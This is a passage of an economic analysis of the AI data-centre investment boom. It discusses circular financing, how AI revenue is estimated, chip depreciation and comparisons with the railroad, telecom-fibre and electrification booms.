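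Chip makers also help finance their own sales. Elon Musk's company xAI arranged for a $20 billion special-purpose vehicle to buy Nvidia chips and lease them to xAI, and Nvidia reportedly agreed to put in $2 billion, a tenth of the total, according to CoStar, a property data company. Nvidia has also made up to $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments to support new data centers, including promises to pay landlords if tenants default. In November, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip maker AMD agreed to buy $26 billion of shares in Anthropic's stock market listing, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* (2026). That is more than a third of the roughly $68.5 billion Anthropic hoped to raise, and all four investors also sell it chips or computing.

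The best reply is to count only what customers pay, and to count it once. In *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, DeLong describes an estimate that does this and finds that customers paid $30 billion for generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. Application companies kept $2.5 billion of that, model developers kept $5 billion, and data center operators received the other $22.5 billion. The total excludes investments, such as Nvidia's in xAI. Anthropic has also become less dependent on its largest customers. Lorica notes that the top five accounted for 21 percent of its revenue, down from 36 percent, and that no customer accounted for more than 10 percent.

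It is less clear whether later estimates avoid double counting. Catalyst says that OpenAI and Anthropic earn more than half of all actual AI revenue, but their combined revenue of about $118 billion a year is about a third of Azhar's $345 billion. Either Azhar includes many sales that Catalyst leaves out, or he counts some money twice, first when a customer pays Anthropic and again when Anthropic pays for computing.

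Circular financing remains dangerous even when there are real customers. The $30 billion those customers paid was far less than the roughly $97 billion that Nvidia and other chip designers took in during the same quarter, so investors and lenders still had to finance most of the chip purchases. If that financing stopped, Nvidia would lose sales just as its guarantees came due.

### Progress outside software

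Kedrosky's case for a bust also relied on his view, which he gave in a December 2025 conversation with Krugman, that models were near a dead end outside software. Software suits AI training unusually well because a computer can run a program and check whether it works. If progress had stopped in other fields, programmers would have had to pay for most of the data centers.

The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is a good test of this premise. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design and video, and measures how often evaluators find the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects at launch. Models kept improving, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's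 GPT-6 Astra.

AI companies' revenue has broadened less than their models' abilities. Anthropic's growth in 2026 came largely from Claude Code, its programming tool. According to SaaStr, employers paid less than $75 a month on average for each business user without Claude Code, and about 20 times as much for each of the heaviest 5 percent of its users. Customers may take a while to pay for abilities that models gained only this year, and an agent that still fails on most projects needs someone to check its work.

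In a November retrospective, *Framing the AI Moment, and What We Got Wrong*, Kedrosky (2026) wrote that events had largely matched his expectations, though he had underestimated how entangled the boom would become with government. His wider argument still holds, even though the premise failed. The internet also proved as useful as its enthusiasts hoped, but many of the companies that laid its cables still went bankrupt.

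### Falling cost per task

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given AI benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Cheaper AI opens up uses that were too expensive before. But if the saving comes from using less computing per task, the same chips can do 13 times as many tasks, and some will sit idle unless customers want that many, as fiber did after the telecom boom. If competition between developers lowers the cost instead, the chips stay busy but earn less.

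The effect of lower prices on total spending depends on how much more customers buy. Models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and developers usually charge by the token. According to CFA UK's summary, Exponential View finds that each 10 percent fall in the token price raises usage by 12 to 18 percent. If usage rises by 12 percent, total spending rises by less than 1 percent, since customers buy 1.12 times as much at 0.9 times the price. If usage rises by 18 percent, spending rises by about 6 percent.

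These small differences compound, because a 13-fold fall in price is equivalent to about 24 successive cuts of 10 percent. Spending would rise by a fifth at the lower response and more than quadruple at the higher one. For spending to grow by the 64 percent that the committed data centers need, usage would have to rise by a little over 13 percent with each cut, which is near the bottom of Exponential View's range.

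The calculation is only illustrative, because the prices customers pay fall more slowly than Epoch AI's measure. Many customers switch to a better model instead of buying last year's abilities at a lower price. Better models also attract new customers at any given price.

Recent evidence suggests a weaker response to lower prices. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, attributes the summer slowdown among heavy users mainly to cheaper models. Anthropic said price cuts and discounts had reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Zhao cites Ramp data in which usage kept growing quickly while spending was flat or falling. However, customers sometimes need months to find new uses for a cheaper product, and spending by Ramp's top 1 percent rose almost 12 percent between August and September.

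### Two formal studies

Wachter and Wachter estimate how much growth companies must expect, given how much they invest. In their model, a company buys chips and buildings until the last dollar it spends just breaks even. If AI becomes more productive, the amount of capital worth owning rises in proportion. Investment rises by much more, because companies have to buy the additional capital as well as replace what wears out. For example, a company that owns $100 of equipment and replaces a quarter of it each year invests $25. To expand to 2.7 times as much equipment in one year, it would have to invest $195 that year.

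Wachter and Wachter estimate that the hyperscalers' capex will be about seven times as high in 2027 as in 2022, when it was $155 billion. To justify the increase, AI would have to become about 2.7 times as productive, which by itself would add 5 percentage points to American economic growth by 2030. They then allow for a further jump of the same size in each of two years, each with a 50 percent chance. There is a one in four chance that neither jump happens and a one in four chance that both do, which would raise the extra growth to 58 points.

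The model assumes that companies don't knowingly overspend, so these numbers can show what would make the investment worthwhile but not that it will be. If rivals are racing for market share, as in Rungcharoenkitkul's model, they may invest this much while expecting far less growth. The 2027 figure is the paper's own estimate, because none of the five companies had issued formal guidance for that year.

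In *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, Wang and Chen (2026) combine several tests into a framework for judging whether investors are paying too much for AI companies, and explain what each test can detect. The most direct compares a company's price with an estimate of what its future income is worth today. A large gap may mean a bubble, or that the estimate left out a valuable opportunity. Other tests use only past prices. One checks for self-reinforcing growth, in which prices rise ever faster, and another for the accelerating swings that sometimes come before a crash. These tests can identify explosive prices but can't show whether good news justified them. A further test is whether capital spending will pay for itself, which depends on how long equipment lasts, how fully customers use it and what they will pay.

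Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They see the most danger in highly valued private model developers, application companies with thin profits and speculative data center projects, and the least in the big listed infrastructure companies that already earn large profits. Their conclusion rests more on published evidence about revenue, spending and valuations than on new statistical tests. A bubble in share prices also wouldn't prove that companies had built too many data centers, because investors can overpay for a company whose data centers are full. Overbuilding can also happen without a bubble in share prices.

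## What past booms left behind, and what AI data centers would leave

A boom can ruin the people who finance it and still leave a country better off. When a railroad or a cable company fails, its track or cable remains. A new owner buys it for a fraction of what it cost to build and, with little debt, can charge prices that would have bankrupted the builder.

The best-known version of this view comes from the economist Carlota Perez, in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She divides the period since the 1770s into five technological revolutions and finds a similar sequence in each. Investors put money into the new technology and its infrastructure for two or three decades, eventually far more than profits can justify. Then there is a crash, followed by a "deployment period" in which the rest of the economy learns to use what the boom built. Perez thinks the mania helps,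 because it pays for networks that cautious investors would have built slowly or not at all. But in her view, prosperity also depends on governments and institutions adapting.

Others have applied the idea to AI. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, said in October 2025 that AI was in an "industrial bubble" and that society would keep the inventions after investors had taken their losses. Ben Thompson, of the newsletter Stratechery, argued a month later that the boom's legacy might be power plants and chip factories. Perez herself sees AI as a late stage of the computer revolution that began in the 1970s, so under her theory an AI crash would not necessarily lead to a new golden age.

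The builders could also lose money even if the technology works. Smith (2025) points out in *The AI Bust Scenario That No One Is Talking About* that AI might spread very fast and still earn no profit. If competition pushed prices down to cost, most of the gain would go to the people who use AI.

### What the railroads were worth

The Northern Pacific's unsold bonds brought down Jay Cooke's bank in 1873. The railroad gave its bondholders preferred stock in 1875 and completed its line to the Pacific Northwest in 1883. It went bankrupt again ten years later, but the trains kept running. It is difficult to say how much the country gained from lines like this one.

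In 1964, the economic historian Robert Fogel tried to measure what railroads were worth to the economy by working out what it would have cost to move the freight of 1890 by river, canal and wagon. If a railroad carried a ton of wheat for $5 and the next best route cost $8, the railroad saved society $3. Fogel added the lost value of farmland that, without railroads, would have been too far from water to be worth farming. His total came to about 2.7 percent of GDP, which surprised historians who had thought the railroads indispensable.

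Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, started from land prices instead. They mapped the freight network and calculated each county's "market access", which is high if it can ship cheaply to many large markets. Then they measured how much farmland rose in value as railroads improved that access between 1870 and 1890. Land values are a good measure of the gains because land, unlike workers and goods, can't move to wherever it earns most. They estimate that removing every railroad in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 60 percent, and that more canals and better country roads would have made up little of the loss. At an interest rate of 8 percent, $100 of lost land value equals $8 of lost income a year. On that kind of conversion, the whole loss comes to 3.2 percent of GDP, not far from Fogel's figure.

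Both estimates assume that the rest of the economy was efficient, but *Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) found that it wasn't. In the manufacturing censuses, the average county's factories spent only about 80 cents on labor, materials and capital for every dollar of goods they sold. An extra $80 of inputs would therefore have produced about $100 of goods, but something, perhaps a shortage of credit, kept factories too small. Cheaper transport led them to expand, and the older methods miss the gain of about $20 on each extra $80 of inputs.

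Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that without railroads, productivity in 1890 would have been 5.5 percent lower, assuming the same total population. Adding this to Fogel's estimate of 2.7 percent roughly triples it. Their estimate of the loss rises to 27 percent when they assume a smaller population because fewer immigrants would have come.

They estimate that the railroads returned 48 percent a year to society on $8 billion of capital. The railroad companies captured only 7 percent of that return, so they earned about 3.4 percent on their capital when the average mortgage paid about 8 percent. The 48 percent seems to rest on the larger estimate of the loss, since 48 percent of $8 billion is $3.8 billion a year, or roughly 30 percent of GDP at the time. With a fixed population, the return to society would be closer to 15 percent by rough arithmetic, still more than four times what the railroads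 earned.

So the railroads are a strong example of an investment that did poorly for investors but was worth a great deal to everyone else. They are weaker evidence that the country needed the bubbles, because all these studies compare the railroads of 1890 with no railroads at all. A calmer boom might have built most of the same lines a few years later and skipped the ones that ran beside a rival's.

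### Who bought the fiber

After the telecom bust, new owners bought networks at steep discounts. Global Crossing, which had laid cable under the Atlantic and the Pacific, listed $22.4 billion of assets when it filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. The next year a Singaporean company, ST Telemedia, bought 61.5 percent of it for $250 million. Tyco, an industrial conglomerate, had spent about $3 billion on an undersea network and agreed in 2004 to sell it to the Indian carrier VSNL for $130 million, roughly 4 percent of what it had spent.

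On land, the network operator Level 3 bought several failed or struggling rivals. A group of American universities acquired dark fiber, cable that has been laid but carries no traffic, for a research network called National LambdaRail. By 2005, Google was hiring people to negotiate for dark fiber. YouTube opened that year and Netflix began streaming in 2007, and both needed long-distance capacity at far lower prices than the telecom companies had planned to charge. Krugman remarked that everything promised in the old advertisements of Qwest, one of the builders, came true, but not for Qwest.

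Fiber suited this kind of rescue because a strand that nobody used in 2002 was almost as good in 2008, and its buyer could fit the newest optical equipment at each end. The equipment from the boom was obsolete by then, but it had cost less than digging the trenches. In an AI data center, the equipment is the most expensive part.

### Forty years from power station to productivity

Even when the assets last, their benefits can arrive too late for the people who paid for them. The economic historian Paul David described the best-known case in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Public power stations opened in London and New York in 1882, but at the end of the century electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half only around 1920.

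A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. The first factories to electrify mostly replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some coal but changed little else. The big gains came when each machine got its own motor. Owners could then put up light single-story buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. But making these changes meant building a new factory, and the old ones were still usable. David found that the spread of these smaller motors could account for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

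AI may be at a similar stage. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) calls the signs of higher productivity from AI "debatable and not large". Apollo's *No Signs of AI in the Productivity Data* reports none.

A long delay before the gains arrive would be hard on lenders. A lender who wants to earn 7 percent a year needs $140 back for every $100 lent if repayment takes five years, and $387 if it takes twenty. The power stations of 1900 could keep running while factories reorganized, but chips that last five years would need replacing three times during a twenty-year wait.

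But companies repay their lenders from sales, which can come well before national productivity rises. Early power companies sold electricity for lighting and streetcars decades before most factories changed their layout, much as AI companies now sell heavily to programmers. The delay becomes dangerous when repaying debts depends on customers who have not yet reorganized. AI builders are probably in this position, because the capacity planned for 2032 would need about ten times today's AI revenue.

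### A warehouse full of bananas

Kedrosky doubts that AI will leave much for a second owner. He told Krugman that a data center full of GPUs is "like a warehouse full of bananas", because its contents soon lose their usefulness. He had made the same objection in his July 2025 essay, in a passage Willison quoted: "These are not railroads—we aren't building century-long infrastructure."

Kedrosky thinks wear is a bigger problem for AI chips than obsolescence. Training a model keeps thousands of chips running at full load day and night, which puts them under constant heat stress. Inference, or answering users, is a lighter load that rises by day and falls at night. He compares training chips to a car that has run two 24-hour races, and inference chips to one that has spent about the same 50 hours on Sunday drives to church. Some worn chips keep running but more slowly, so operators have to search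 for them.

He puts the average time before a chip fails at about two and a half years and says that a data center with 10,000 or 20,000 GPUs should expect a failure every three or four hours. These figures are inconsistent, because a failure every three or four hours means each chip averages 3.4 to 4.6 years between failures in a data center with 10,000 chips, and about seven to nine years in one with 20,000.

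Meta's published record of training its Llama 3 model in 2024 points toward the longer lifetimes. Over 54 days, the training run on 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions, or one every three hours. About 268 of these came from the GPUs or their memory. Even if each of those had destroyed a chip, which is unlikely, the failure rate would have been about 11 percent a year. At that rate, about half the chips would still be working after six years. The record covers new chips over less than two months, so it can't show whether failures become more common with age.

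Obsolescence may therefore matter more than Kedrosky allows. A chip that still works is worth little if a newer one can do the same job for less than the old one's electricity costs.

### What older chips still earn

So far, older AI chips have stayed in demand. In November 2025 the chief executive of CoreWeave said that its A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, were fully booked. When a contract for a batch of newer H100s expired, another customer took them at 95 percent of the original price. Google said the same month that its own seven- and eight-year-old AI chips were in full use. In 2026 Anthropic reported a premium for computing at short notice, which suggests that old chips were still in demand that year.

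Such rents are a poor guide to what the chips would earn in a bust. Customers will pay well for old chips during a shortage because they can't get new ones. In a glut, they could rent new chips cheaply, and owners would switch off the older ones first.

The companies also assume fairly long server lives in their accounts. In 2025, Microsoft and Alphabet spread the cost of servers over about six years and Meta over five and a half, while Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five. Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before 2008, argued that two to three years was more realistic. Assuming a longer life raises reported profits in the early years, whether or not the chips last that long.

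Lenders have started to depend on these lifetimes too. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that AI companies are beginning to finance chips the way airlines finance aircraft, through leases and loans secured on the equipment. An aircraft can fly for decades and serve many airlines, but chips have a shorter life and their value also depends on how AI models change. Repossessed chips may therefore be worth much less than the lender expected.

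The technology industry usually answers Kedrosky that the chips matter less than the "powered shell", a building with electricity and cooling that can take new chips when the old ones wear out. He replied that even if the shell were free, the chips would still be 60 to 70 percent of the cost. He is right about the cost of construction, but a shell's value also depends on how hard it is to replace. While companies wait years for a grid connection, a site that already has one can be worth more than it cost. A bust would probably shorten the wait and reduce that advantage.

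Older data center buildings would also need a costly refit because a rack of servers used to draw 5 to 10 kilowatts, but according to Van Nieuwerburgh, a modern AI rack can draw 80 to 120 or more.

Trained models and the knowledge of how to make them would also survive. A model is a file, so it doesn't wear out, and once its developer has published it, anyone with suitable chips can keep using it after the developer goes out of business. But newer models soon make it less valuable. The knowledge may last longest, since engineers take it with them to their next employer.

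### A one-gigawatt campus after six years

At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, a one-gigawatt campus costs $41 billion, with $28 billion going to computing equipment and $13 billion to buildings and power. Suppose that the buildings and power supply last 25 years, that a railroad of the same cost would last 40, and that each asset loses the same amount of value every year. The two lifetimes for chips are also assumptions.

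| Asset costing $41 billion | Yearly depreciation | Value after six years |
|---|---|---|
| AI campus, chips last three years | $9.9 billion | $9.9 billion (24%) |
| AI campus, chips last five years | $6.1 billion | $9.9 billion (24%) |
| Railroad lasting 40 years | $1.0 billion | $34.9 billion (85%) |

The campus is worth the same after six years in both cases because the chips are gone by then, leaving only the buildings and power supply. If the chips lasted eight years, $16.9 billion, or 41 percent, would remain. That is a large improvement, but still less than half of what the railroad retains.

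A bust would still give users some cheap computing. Suppose the chips last five years, the original owner wants a 7 percent return and the campus costs $0.9 billion a year to run, as Epoch AI estimates. The owner would need about $9.9 billion of revenue in the first year. Someone who bought the campus after three years for a fifth of its cost would need about $5.4 billion a year to recover the whole price and earn the same return in the two years the chips had left. Customers might pay a little over half as much as before. But after those two years someone would have to spend heavily on new chips, whereas the buyers of dark fiber had cheap capacity for decades.

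The first owner of an AI data center has much less time to earn a return than the first owner of a railroad had. Slok (2026) asks in *The Market Is Asking Questions* whether AI revenue will grow fast enough to cover the cost of capital "before the assets depreciate".

### Gross and net investment

Computers' short lifetimes also affect how the AI boom compares in size with earlier ones. The usual comparisons, as shares of GDP, use gross investment, which is all spending by companies on new assets. Net investment subtracts the wear and ageing of existing assets, so it measures only the growth in the stock of assets. Research Affiliates' *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* notes that gross investment was a reasonable stand-in for net when companies were buying steel mills and railroad track, which lasted for decades, but is not for computers. Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble*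 also warns that computers depreciate so quickly that gross investment in them is much larger than net.

Two recent comparisons of gross investment disagree about whether AI will exceed the railroads. *The macro implications of the AI investment boom* (Slok, van Steenis and colleagues, 2026) puts railroad investment at 2.3 percent of GDP and AI investment at 1.9 percent, using hyperscaler capex from 2022 through 2029. Van Nieuwerburgh's September forecast put AI well ahead.

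A rough conversion to net investment removes most of AI's lead over the railroads. If builders spent the same amount each year for eight years, divided as in the one-gigawatt campus, the assets would end up worth about 48 percent of what they cost if chips last five years, and 39 percent if they last three. Railroads built evenly over twenty years and lasting forty would be worth 75 percent of what they cost. Van Nieuwerburgh's AI forecast then falls from 3.63 percent of GDP to between 1.4 and 1.7 percent, and his railroad figure from 2.24 to 1.7 percent. AI's figure would be somewhat higher if spending rose over the eight years, as his forecast implies, because more of the chips would be new at the end.

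Gross spending shows how much money investors must find and how much demand would disappear if construction stopped. Slok (2026), in *The Daily Spark*, attributes about 65 percent of recent American growth to AI investment, before subtracting imports. That figure includes both chips that add capacity and chips that replace failed ones. Net investment is a fairer measure of what a boom leaves behind, because much of the spending on AI only maintains the existing stock.

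Replacing the equipment may cost less than buying the original did, because chips improve. If the price of a given amount of computing halved every two and a half years, the owner could match the campus's $28 billion of equipment five years later for $7 billion. But if rivals had all bought $28 billion of the newer chips, the owner would struggle to charge the old prices.

As companies accumulate AI capital, they have to spend more to replace it. Conard (2026) summarizes an estimate in which AI capital spending is $560 billion in 2026 and, if investment stays high, companies have $3.5 trillion of AI capital in service by 2030, after depreciation. At the depreciation rate for a campus with five-year chips, that capital would lose at least $520 billion of value a year. Companies would then have to spend nearly as much each year as in 2026 just to maintain the capital's value.
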